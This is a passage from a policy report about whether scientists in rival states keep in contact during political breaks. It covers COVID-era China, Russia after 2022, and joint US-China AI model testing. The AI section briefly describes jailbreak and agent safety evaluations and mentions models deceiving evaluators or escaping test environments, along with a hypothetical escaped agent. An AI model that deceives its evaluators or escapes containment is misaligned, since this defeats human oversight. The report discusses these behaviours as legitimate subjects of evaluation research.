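| 5 January | Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finishes its own genome and reports it to the authorities. | |
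| 11 January | China CDC and two other teams release genomes after Zhang's. | Edward Holmes, an Australian colleague, posts Zhang's genome. |
| 13 January | An official tells visiting experts that limited transmission between people "cannot be excluded". | Thailand confirms the first case abroad. |
| 20 January | The physician Zhong Nanshan confirms publicly that the virus spreads between people. | |
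| 23 January | Wuhan locks down. | The United States has had a confirmed case for two days. |

Chinese laboratories therefore knew they were dealing with a new coronavirus two weeks before the world had its genome. According to WHO's account of the influenza system, GISAID published the first complete genome within 48 hours of its completion. That is hard to reconcile with a China CDC paper that Gao co-wrote. *A Novel Coronavirus Genome Identified in a Cluster of Pneumonia Cases* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) dates the first complete genome to 3 January, eight days before anyone posted one on GISAID. China's official timeline gives 7 January.

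The order of 3 January told laboratories to hand their samples to institutions the government had chosen or destroy them on the spot. U.S. Right to Know's *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows* quotes a machine translation of the order, which forbade anyone to release information "to the outside world without authorization". The group campaigns on the pandemic's origins, but Caixin had seen the same order in 2020. According to CBS News, officials later said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and to have four state laboratories identify it at the same time, so that the results would be consistent. Both are ordinary concerns in an outbreak, but neither explains why Shi Zhengli's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had decoded the virus by 2 January, could not publish the sequence or warn people.

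Wuhan's mayor said on national television that the law on infectious diseases stopped the city, too, from releasing information without approval from higher authorities. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear who decided what to withhold in those weeks. So Gao, or anyone else a foreign colleague might have telephoned, may not have been able to authorise the release of more information.

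### What the two directors' contact achieved

Redfield's contact with Gao is the closest these events came to the telephone call that the argument about emergencies relies on. Redfield told senators that the two agencies had been in touch as early as 2 January and that he had spoken to his counterpart on 3 January. According to the South China Morning Post's *US CDC had ‘very good interaction’ with China after coronavirus outbreak* (2020), he added that this scientific contact was "different than the broader government level". He briefed the health secretary, Alex Azar, who had his staff alert the White House National Security Council.

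The United States then did fairly little. On 6 January the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (US CDC) issued its lowest level of travel alert, advising visitors to Wuhan to wash their hands and avoid animals. Screening at three airports began on 17 January, and Azar first briefed President Trump the next day. A bolder response would have required knowing that people were infecting one another, which Gao's government did not confirm until 20 January. An American health official told Reuters that Gao had told Redfield the virus looked like a new coronavirus. There is no sign that Gao shared the genome or warned about transmission, and it is not known how much he knew about transmission on 3 January.

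Redfield also offered Gao a team of American specialists on 4 January, and he and Azar repeated the offer in an official letter two days later. Gao was friendly and took Redfield's call, but he could not, or at least did not, get the team into China. Two American experts entered in mid-February as part of a WHO mission, by which time China had reported more than 75,000 cases.

### Zhang Yongzhen and Edward Holmes

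The genome of the new coronavirus reached researchers abroad in January 2020 because two scientists knew each other. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist at Fudan University, received a swab from Wuhan on 3 January and had a complete genome by 2 a.m. on 5 January. He told officials that the virus resembled SARS, the coronavirus that killed 774 people in 2002–2003, and that it spread through the airways. He also submitted the sequence to GenBank, the US National Institutes of Health's public database, but its checks can take days or weeks.

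On the morning of 11 January, Zhang was on a plane in Shanghai, about to take off, when Holmes called from Sydney and asked for permission to publish the genome. "I asked Eddie to give me one minute to think," Zhang recalls in TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out*, and then he agreed. Holmes posted the genome on Virological.org, a website where virologists share early data, and China CDC released its own sequences later that day.

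Lili Ren, a Chinese virologist, had submitted a nearly identical sequence to GenBank even earlier, on 28 December, according to VOA News' *Chinese Researcher Submitted COVID Virus Sequence*. The submission lacked required information, Ren did not answer a request for it, and GenBank deleted the entry on 16 January. Jesse Bloom, an American virologist, told the Portland Press Herald that two extra weeks would have made a tangible difference to people's lives. His claim assumes somebody abroad would have spotted the entry, but nobody abroad was looking on 28 December. An American institution twice held the genome without recognising it. One telephone call between colleagues got it published the same morning, which is good evidence for the value of personal ties.

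The evidence on permission is worse. On 12 January the Shanghai health authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification" and gave no reason. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close* cites a source at the centre who said it had asked four times to reopen and received no answer. Zhang denies that the closure was a punishment or that it lasted long. WordDisk's *Zhang Yongzhen* reports that he told Nature he had not known of the ban on publishing, that the laboratory had to update its safety procedures after building work, and that coronavirus research resumed by the end of January. But the laboratory had passed its annual safety inspection on 5 January, and Zhang may not be able to speak freely because he still has to work in China.

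Holmes describes a campaign against his colleague Zhang, who he says lost a post at China CDC and could no longer collaborate with some former partners (Associated Press, *Chinese scientist who first published COVID sequence stages protest*, 2024). In 2024 Zhang slept outside his laboratory after the centre that housed it evicted his team. He then appears to have regained access, according to Chemistry World's *Chinese scientist who published Sars-CoV-2 genome without approval regains access to lab*. Think Global Health reports that the eviction followed the end of his agreement with the centre, so it may have been unrelated to the genome's release. Even so, Chinese virologists will probably remember what happened to Zhang when they decide whether to answer a foreign colleague's call in the next outbreak.

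### A genome, but no warning and no samples

Laboratories abroad used the genome at once, without needing a patient or a sample from Wuhan. On 13 January WHO published a test from a Berlin laboratory, and on the same day the American company Moderna and US government scientists finalized the sequence for their vaccine. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The Chinese government released the genome soon after Zhang did, so his decision may have saved only days. The Associated Press' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) found that China held the genome back for more than a week after three state laboratories had it. It's impossible to know how much longer the delay would have lasted without Holmes's post.

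Scientific contacts did much less to warn the world that the virus was spreading between people. Wuhan doctors suspected this by late December. One of them, Zhang Jixian, thought it unlikely that three members of a family would catch the same disease at once unless it was infectious. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned former classmates online, and a hospital official told Ai Fen, head of an emergency department, not to discuss the cases even with her husband. The official case count did not rise while two political congresses met in Wuhan. A notice in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) lists 41 cases, none since 3 January, and reports "no clear evidence" that the virus passed easily between people.

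Zhang Jixian made her report more than three weeks before the government confirmed transmission. A study by Chinese, British and American scientists, cited by TIME, estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases if it had imposed its restrictions one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had done so three weeks earlier. These figures are modelled and cover only cases inside China, and a foreign government that had heard a rumour would not have locked down Wuhan. But they suggest that a warning about transmission, which nobody had permission to give, mattered more than the genome.

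People who went to Wuhan learned slightly more than people who telephoned. On 13 January, a National Health Commission official told visitors from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao that limited transmission between people could not be ruled out. One of the Taiwanese experts concluded on the spot that it was certainly happening, a week before the public heard about it.

No virus samples came out of China in January. James Le Duc, who had run a high-security laboratory in Texas with a formal research agreement with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, asked his contacts there for the virus late that month but did not receive it. His laboratory eventually got its first sample from the US CDC. WHO was still asking China for biological material on 28 January. A government can stop a sample far more easily than a genome, because a sample needs a cold box, a courier and export papers, while Zhang could release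 the genome by giving his approval from a plane. Similarly, a government would find it easier to block access to the model behind an AI agent than to stop a warning about the agent.

### The staff cuts in Beijing

US CDC had had people in China for thirty years, but few were left when the outbreak began. *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) reports that the agency's staff there fell from 47 to 14 by December 2019, and the number of Americans from eight to three. The programme for detecting new diseases lost all four of its Americans. One reason was that a five-year fund Congress had set up after the 2014 Ebola outbreak ran out in 2019. Sources quoted in Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* also blamed the White House, which they said saw the relationship as one-sided.

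The most important loss was probably Linda Quick, who trained Chinese outbreak investigators and was the only American from the U.S. CDC based inside China CDC. She left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end. Bao-Ping Zhu, who once held the post, told Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak* that an adviser with close Chinese colleagues often hears of outbreaks early, and that governments "could have moved much faster" if someone had been there. Thomas Frieden, a former director of the U.S. CDC, thought it possible. The agency said the cut had nothing to do with when it learned of the cases. Scott McNabb, who worked there for 20 years, doubted that an adviser would have made a big difference, because he thought the problem was how the Chinese government handled information.

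McNabb is probably right about news that an outbreak existed. The Wuhan notice leaked within 12 minutes, and ProMED had a translation the next day, so Quick could have gained a few days at most. Zhu has a better case on transmission between people, because that stayed hidden for more than three weeks and Quick's former trainees were the sort of people China sent to investigate. If ten of them knew, and each independently had a 10% chance of telling her despite the order, the chance that at least one would tell her is about 65%. But all ten would have been reading about the same reprimands, so their decisions would not have been independent. If fear silenced either all of them or none, the chance would stay near 10%.

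A warning from Quick would also have had to persuade officials in Washington, where Redfield's call had led to a hand-washing notice. The agency still had an American influenza expert in Beijing in January 2020, and nobody has credited that person with an early warning either.

### WHO and its rules in 2026

The US government can withdraw permission too. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, but within a week of the order a senior official had told US CDC staff to stop all work with WHO immediately and wait for guidance, the Associated Press reported. American influenza specialists still joined WHO's strain meeting by video in February 2025. WHO listed seven collaborating centres in 2026, as many as in 2022, which suggests that the one in Atlanta kept its place.

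WHO's remaining members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. It would set up an arrangement similar to the one for influenza, in which manufacturers quickly get samples and sequences of other dangerous pathogens and set aside part of their production for WHO in return. Governments left the details to an annex due before the World Health Assembly in May 2026. The agreement cannot open for signature without the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications, so it is unlikely to bind any country before 2027.

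A system like the one for influenza might have covered the Wuhan samples. The International Health Regulations, which bound both China and the United States in 2020, already covered the warning about transmission. They require a state to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it and then keep giving WHO accurate details. WHO first heard of the outbreak from ProMED, an outbreak-reporting service.

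## Which scientific ties with Russia survived the 2022 invasion

A government can end a tie between scientists outright, or make it so awkward that their institutions end it themselves. In this report, a tie is durable if people on both sides still exchange data, equipment or visits after a political break. An agreement that survives only on paper does not count. Premise 3, that the ties outlast a break, requires this kind of durability. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is a good test because it strained dozens of scientific projects at once, and they differed in their legal basis and in how much each side needed the other.

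### CERN and the institute at Dubna

About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). On 8 March 2022 CERN's Council, made up of representatives of its member governments, suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations, but let existing work continue. CERN's five-year agreement with Russia renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. In December 2023 the Council decided to let it lapse, and CERN (2023) announced that all relations with Russian institutions would end on 30 November 2024, 33 months after the invasion.

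About 500 scientists stood to lose access to CERN, according to *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024), an AFP report in Dawn. The ban applied to institutions, so Russian physicists employed elsewhere could stay, and about 90 found positions in Europe or the United States. Roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year. CERN and its partners also had to replace Russian contributions worth 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, plus equipment for upgrades worth 50 million francs. This was inconvenient, but CERN could afford it with a budget of more than a billion francs a year.

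In June 2024, however, the same Council decided not to end CERN's agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow (CERN, 2024). That agreement was due to expire two months after Russia's. CERN's director-general, Fabiola Gianotti, described JINR as an intergovernmental organisation that had worked with CERN since 1957. JINR has 16 member countries, but Russia supplies nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff.

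JINR and CERN still cooperate, but only to finish existing work, and only scientists who were already involved may take part. According to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), the two organisations also cancelled their joint conferences and seminars and barred each other's scientists from their committees. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist from Dubna who now works in Germany, told Physics Today that a joint summer school had inspired him as a student. Young physicists in Dubna can no longer join CERN's work that way, so the number of people with personal ties will shrink as older physicists retire.

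### Reactors, spacecraft and lasers

Russia stayed in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, after the 2022 invasion. It contributes 9.1% of the project, according to Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*. Reagan and Gorbachev promoted the idea during the Cold War, and the other six founding members cannot exclude Russia, as Science|Business explained in 2022. On 1 November 2022 a ship left St Petersburg with a 200-tonne Russian-built magnet. The magnet reached the site on 10 February 2023, World Nuclear News' *ITER* reported.

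Contact at ITER has even grown. In June 2026 the project signed a cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian nuclear research centre under Western sanctions. In July Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, brought a delegation of 20 and called ITER "a unique space of trust", according to ITER's *Member visit* (2026). The founding agreement, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006), provides for the project's governing council to meet twice a year, which gives officials from both sides a regular reason to talk.

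ITER's partners could replace the Russian parts if they had to. The director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, told The Economist that no member's contribution was indispensable but that finding substitutes could cause delays, according to Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*. The project is already more than a decade late. The European Court of Auditors warned that Russia's involvement also risked further delay, Science|Business reported.

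Of the surviving ties, the International Space Station involves the strongest mutual dependence. Russian spacecraft raise its orbit, and American solar panels supply much of the power for the Russian section, so neither side could easily run its half alone. In July 2022 the head of Russia's space agency, Dmitry Rogozin, ordered cosmonauts to "stop working" with a European robotic arm on the station, according to The Moscow Times' *Europe Aborts Joint Mars Mission With Russia* (2022). Within ten days, Rogozin lost his job, NASA and the Russian agency agreed to carry each other's crews, and a Russian cosmonaut and an Italian astronaut did a spacewalk together to work on the arm.

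Rogozin was retaliating over ExoMars, a mission in which Russia was to launch a European rover to Mars in 2022 and supply its landing platform. The European Space Agency's Council unanimously suspended cooperation in March (ESA's *ExoMars suspended* (2022)) and ended it in July. Europe needed Russia at least as much for ExoMars as for ITER, but accepted a delay of several years. The rover was still on the ground, so nobody's safety depended on the partnership.

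Within weeks of the invasion, Germany shut down a working telescope that had flown since 2019 on Spektr-RG, a Russian space observatory (Orlova, 2026, *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*). Russia had also paid for about a quarter of the construction of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, and belonged to it under an international convention. DESY, the German laboratory that runs the laser's accelerator, still suspended visits, conferences and joint publications with Russian institutions.

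### Universities and the Arctic

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had helped to build the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) near Moscow. On 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion, MIT gave notice that it was ending the partnership (MIT (2022)). Three years earlier, it had extended the partnership for five more years despite outside concerns about national security. Interfax's *MIT, Skoltech terminate cooperation over Ukrainian situation* (2022) reports that the two universities had nine three-year projects under way, all begun in mid-2020. Skoltech received 22 termination notices from Western partners in 2022, and by 2026 it had more than 15 agreements with Chinese universities and research centres. Orlova reports that more than 90% of dual degrees between leading Russian universities and Western institutions had closed or paused by 2023–2024.

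Cooperation in the Arctic Council, a forum of the eight Arctic states, partly resumed. In March 2022, while Russia held the chair, the other seven members stopped attending meetings, and in June they restarted some projects without Russia. In February 2024 all eight agreed that the working groups, which study subjects such as pollution and wildlife, could meet again online.

Online meetings could not replace fieldwork in Russia, which has more permafrost than any other country. Most EU and NATO members stopped projects with Russian institutions, according to The Moscow Times' *Alienated From West, Russia's Scientists Grapple With Working in Isolation* (2024). A Russian-born researcher at a Swedish institute told the newspaper that the halt held back work on ancient viruses emerging from thawing ground. Chinese scientists continued to study frozen soil with Russian colleagues.

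### Which feature predicted survival

Three features might explain the different outcomes: a treaty, physical interdependence (each side relying on equipment the other built or runs), and the power of someone outside Russia to end Russian participation.

| Tie | Treaty obligation | Physical interdependence | Who could end Russia's part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN and Russia | No, a renewable five-year agreement | Low | CERN's Council | Ended November 2024 |
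| CERN and JINR | No, a renewable five-year agreement | Low | CERN's Council | Continues without new projects |
| ITER | Yes | High | Only Russia | Continues |
| Space station | Yes | Very high | Only Russia, unless others left too | Continued |
| ExoMars | No, an agency agreement | High | European Space Agency's Council | Ended July 2022 |
| Spektr-RG telescope | No, an agency agreement | High | Germany, for its telescope | Switched off in 2022 |
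| European XFEL | Yes | Low once built | Partner laboratories, for their own work | DESY suspended joint work in 2022 |
| Arctic Council | No, a declaration | None | Each state, by staying away | Paused in 2022, partly resumed online in 2024 |
| MIT and Skoltech | No, a contract | Low | MIT | Ended in a day |

Each feature can be used as a rule for predicting which ties survived. If JINR counts as a survivor and the Arctic Council as a break, the treaty rule is right in seven of the nine cases and wrong on the XFEL and JINR. The interdependence rule is right in six, and two of its three errors are predicting that ExoMars and the German telescope would continue. The rule based on the power to end Russia's part is right in eight and wrong only on JINR.

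The best predictor of whether a tie survived is whether anyone outside Russia could remove Russia, though only by a case or two. ITER and the space station have all three features, so they cannot show which one mattered most. The pattern makes sense because councils and university presidents were under pressure to act against Russia, and most used whatever power they had. A treaty helped when it took that power away, as at ITER. A renewable agreement mostly delayed the end, which is why CERN's tie lasted almost three years longer than MIT's.

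CERN's Council ended its agreement with Russia but chose not to end a similar agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international institute in Russia. The most obvious difference is that JINR has other member countries, and cutting it off would have punished them too.

### Joint papers and personal contact

In 2023, China overtook the United States and Germany as Russia's most frequent partner on scientific papers. Chinese scientists co-wrote 7.4% of Russian papers that year, up from 7.1% in 2021, while the American and German shares had fallen to between 5% and 7%, according to Times Higher Education's *Russian research ‘increasingly isolated’ amid Ukraine war*.

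*Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*, a Times Higher Education article by researchers who study scientific collaboration, disputes the idea that foreigners were abandoning Russian colleagues. International papers with a Russia-based author fell from about 1,450 in April 2022 to about 790 in April 2024. But Russian papers of all kinds fell from 6,265 in January 2022 to 3,282 two years later, so the international share hardly changed. Russian science probably did shrink for internal reasons as well, as the article argues. For premise 3, however, the number of ties matters more than their share, and joint papers had fallen by nearly half.

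Europe's figures look steadier. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) found that nine of the EU's older members collaborated with Russia at much the same rate in 2024 as in 2021. The main drop was in physics and astronomy papers involving several countries, from 16.9% to 14.8%. These figures measure contact imperfectly, because papers can appear a year or more after the work, and a paper with hundreds of authors may list people who have never met. Papers can also understate contact, as when CERN's experimental teams stopped naming Russian institutes in their author lists in spring 2023, although Russian scientists went on working there for another year and a half.

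Conferences give a better idea of who was meeting whom. The number of papers that Russians presented fell to 1,023 in 2022, and to 106 in the part of 2023 covered by Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (2023). Visas and payments had become difficult, but the war does not explain the whole fall, because the Russian government had also stopped rewarding universities for conference papers.

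Nobody counts private calls and messages, but making them has become more dangerous. A law of June 2025 requires approval from the FSB, Russia's security service, before foreigners can take part in listed kinds of research. Orlova counts at least 40 scientists in detention, 14 of them charged with treason. She estimates that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists have left the country. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) found that Russian scholars who had moved abroad worked more with Western and Northern Europe than those who stayed. Their friendships with Western colleagues may well be stronger than before. But the ties that survived best were often with people who could no longer help in an emergency, because a physicist who has fled Moscow is unlikely to have influence with ministers there.

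### The American suspension of 1980

In January 1980, weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the Soviet government exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from Moscow. Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, called it "an act of deliberate bad will" (The Christian Science Monitor's *US scientist says exile will hurt US-Soviet flow*). The academy's council then voted to suspend all joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives with the Soviet Academy for six months (Nature's *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*), but the suspension did not cover individual research visits.

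Physics Today reported in March 1980 that a steady flow of exchange had become "a slow trickle". The academy was only partly responsible for the decline, because the US government had deferred high-level exchanges over Afghanistan before Sakharov's exile. Exchange visits between the academies fell from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s, a drop that the National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) attributes to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation.

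Soviet party papers in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) record that the American academy proposed talks on international security and disarmament in June 1980, before the six months were up, and again in August. In December the party's Central Committee Secretariat approved a visit to Moscow by the academy's new arms control committee. The academy had cut other ties but chose to keep one on the subject where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. This was easier in 1980 because the academy had set its own limits and an end date. In 2022 institutions also had to obey sanctions, and CERN's decision had no end date.

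The Soviet government let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986. He credited Western academies with his release, according to a letter by Handler's successor, Frank Press, held by the National Library of Medicine. But Sakharov could not see how the Politburo had decided, and by then Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting a better reputation abroad.

### Whether to cut ties

Supporters of cutting ties after 2022 made moral and security arguments. Several dozen Russian university rectors had signed a letter backing the war, and MIT called its withdrawal "a rejection of the actions of the Russian government in Ukraine". Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, points out that JINR collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes that are under sanctions for acquiring goods for the military. European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in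 the nuclear sector* (2026) argues that ITER gives Russian institutions access to technology with possible military uses, and that the project's legal immunities make sanctions harder to enforce.

Hannes Jung, a German particle physicist, wants CERN to keep its link with JINR as a channel of communication. Orlova makes a more practical case for keeping some ties. She finds that isolation badly damaged Russian social sciences and humanities, so the world now knows much less about what is happening inside Russia. It did not weaken natural science and technology, which turned to China. She recommends sanctioning people and institutions that directly help the war and supporting scientists who might still be worth talking to.

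Her proposal addresses the security argument fairly well, because a sociologist has little to offer a weapons designer. It doesn't fully address the moral argument, and Russian scientists would bear most of the risk of staying in touch. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors, supports a break but expects relations to resume when the war ends. He may be right, but premise 3 requires ties that work during the break, when an emergency would be hardest to handle.

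The invasion therefore supports premise 3 mainly for projects that partners could not continue without Russia or could not remove Russia from. Joint AI testing would have neither protection at present. Two institutes can test models on their own computers and share the scores, and if a minister told them to stop, they could do so without losing a reactor or stranding an astronaut. In these respects, an AI testing programme looks much more like MIT's partnership with Skoltech than like the space station.

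## Joint model testing and standards work on AI

Governments already test AI models together, but with friendly countries. The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Each member takes part through an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that evaluates AI models and studies their risks. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

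### Three exercises without China

The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025 nine members tested how Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run, handled harmful requests in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

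The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models behaved safely, on average, in about 46% and 23% of tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information. The institutes cared less about these scores than about whether their methods worked. They used two AI models as graders and found that one disagreed with human graders on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%, depending on the language.

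The members did not share the work equally. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while Canada and Kenya have no documented model run in any of the three. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, though the hacking tests in that exercise used software that the American institute had written. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise as of November 2026. In the meantime, members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute.

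No published test has involved government institutes from both the United States and China. The network tested models in Mandarin twice without a Chinese institute, and Australia reran the Mandarin tests in the second exercise as a check.

China's AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 and brings together existing universities, laboratories and state think tanks. An American institute proposing a joint test would first have to settle which of them would run it. Specialists from the two countries would at least recognise each other's concerns. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued non-binding guidance that covers models deceiving evaluators and breaking out of test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

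Some Chinese scholars want technical work with the United States. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter post from May 2026, reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel drills for AI emergencies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested exchanging methods for evaluating and attacking models, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone. China would therefore be unlikely to join a test that an American institute had already designed, although Canada and Kenya have joined tests led by others.

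American caution could be an equally serious obstacle. In September 2026, the White House was reported to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. The British institute wrote that Anthropic had let nobody outside the United States use its Mythos 5.1 model. In October, the British AI minister said the institute was testing the latest models, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If a close ally's access is this uncertain, a Chinese team is very unlikely to get any.

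### How a joint test runs

The hacking and fraud tests in the third exercise are a good guide to what a joint test involves.

1. **Choose the model and the tasks.** British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles from two public collections. Each team could run its own copy without asking a developer for access.
2. **Fix the prompts and tools.** Every agent started with the same instructions, the same tools for running commands and Python code, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.
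3. **Decide how many runs to do.** A model can solve a puzzle once and fail it the next time, so the teams made ten attempts at each. On the easier collection, the two models had mixed results on 49% and 57% of the puzzles. The uncertainty in the scores shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.
4. **Grade the results.** A hacking puzzle has a right answer, but deciding whether an agent behaved safely takes judgement. For the fraud tasks, two AI models graded every attempt, and human graders marked them separately so that the AI grades would not influence them.
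5. **Compare.** In the hacking tests, each team changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect. The choice of puzzle collection mattered most.
6. **Report.** Teams publish their methods and limitations as well as their scores. The members agree that outsiders should be able to repeat an evaluation, but AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists as unresolved how much to reveal when the details could help someone copy a dangerous ability.

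These steps can be harder than they look, even among friendly states. The institutes had to translate the software tools as well as the tasks, and if a name was changed in one but not the other, a tool could fail. An agent that failed for this reason might look safe when a tool error had stopped it.

### When two teams get different scores

Suppose an American and a Chinese team each run the same model on 100 tasks meant to elicit harmful behavior. The American team finds that the model behaves safely in 42 tasks, and the Chinese team finds that it does so in 31.

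The gap could be chance. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a measured figure, is for this gap

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 100 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 100) ≈ 0.068.

The gap of 0.11 is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. If the two methods were equivalent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. With 400 tasks and the same rates, the scores would be 168 and 124, and the standard error would halve to 0.034. The gap would then be about 3.3 standard errors, which chance would produce only about one time in 900.

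This calculation assumes that each team drew its own tasks from a larger pool. If both used the same 100 tasks, they can learn more by comparing their results task by task. Suppose the 31 tasks the Chinese team passed are all among the Americans' 42. The teams then disagree on 11 tasks, always in the same direction. A fair coin flipped 11 times would land the same way every time only about once in 1,000 tries. But if the American team alone passed 27 tasks and the Chinese team alone passed 16, the evidence of a real difference is about as weak as before.

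To find the cause of the gap, the teams can swap transcripts, the records of everything the agent did, and grade each other's. Say the Chinese graders pass 33 of the American transcripts, where the American graders passed 42, and the American graders pass 40 of the Chinese transcripts, where the Chinese graders passed 31. Differences in grading then account for nine points of the 11-point gap, and differences in how the teams ran the model account for at most two.

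The teams now read the transcripts they disagree on. In most of them, the agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question. The Americans counted this as safe because no harm followed, while the Chinese counted it as a failure because the agent had started the task. The same disagreement came up in the third exercise, where human graders failed such agents and some AI graders passed them.

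Joint testing would teach each team what the other means by its safety terms, which would be useful in an emergency. If an American official reported that an escaped agent had "behaved safely", a Chinese evaluator would know that it might still have begun an attack, and would ask whether it had. The teams would also learn how willing the other side was to hand over transcripts that made its own work look careless.

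Finding the cause of a difference in results can also reveal more than a team wants to share. If the Chinese team solved more hacking puzzles than the American team with the same model, the reason might be a better technique for getting the most out of the model, and explaining the gap would then mean giving that technique away.

### Standards work in SC 42

American and Chinese specialists work together on AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42, in 2017. It first met in Beijing in 2018, and the American national standards body runs its secretariat. Countries send experts, many of them from companies and universities, who draft texts in working groups and revise them in response to comments. Each participating country then has one vote. Writing a standard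 usually takes about three years. The committee's output includes a vocabulary of AI terms and a standard for how organisations manage their AI systems.

Outside university research, SC 42 is the clearest current example of American and Chinese specialists working repeatedly on a shared technical task in AI. Its standards are voluntary, so they can probably avoid Trump's objection to "globalist" regulation of AI, which he repeated in Shenzhen, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. But members vote as countries, and a company's delegate may also want a standard that suits the company's products. SC 42 mostly deals with how companies should describe and manage AI. It doesn't investigate incidents, and its experts have no obvious role in one.

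### Four areas of work and four risks

The most systematic attempt to judge which technical work rivals could safely share is Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They consider four areas:

- **Verification** means ways of checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model.
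- **Protocols** are written procedures and standards, including rules for reporting incidents.
- **Infrastructure** means shared computers and software for safety research.
- **Evaluations** are methods for measuring what models can do and how safely they behave.

They then ask whether cooperation on each could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm. The table summarises their answers.

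| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable if the claims concern facts both sides know | A concern, especially with inspections of data centres or chips | A hidden flaw could let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out security details | No direct harm, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
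| Infrastructure | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Significant, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | A concern if teams share techniques for getting more out of models | Depends on the subject, with hacking among the worst | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint tests |

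Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise rivals to avoid the harder two. Their case on protocols is convincing. They acknowledge that Chinese participants have sometimes used international telecoms standards to China's advantage, but regard such misuse as an exception. They also note that experts from 30 countries, including the United States and China, worked on a 2024 scientific report about AI safety.

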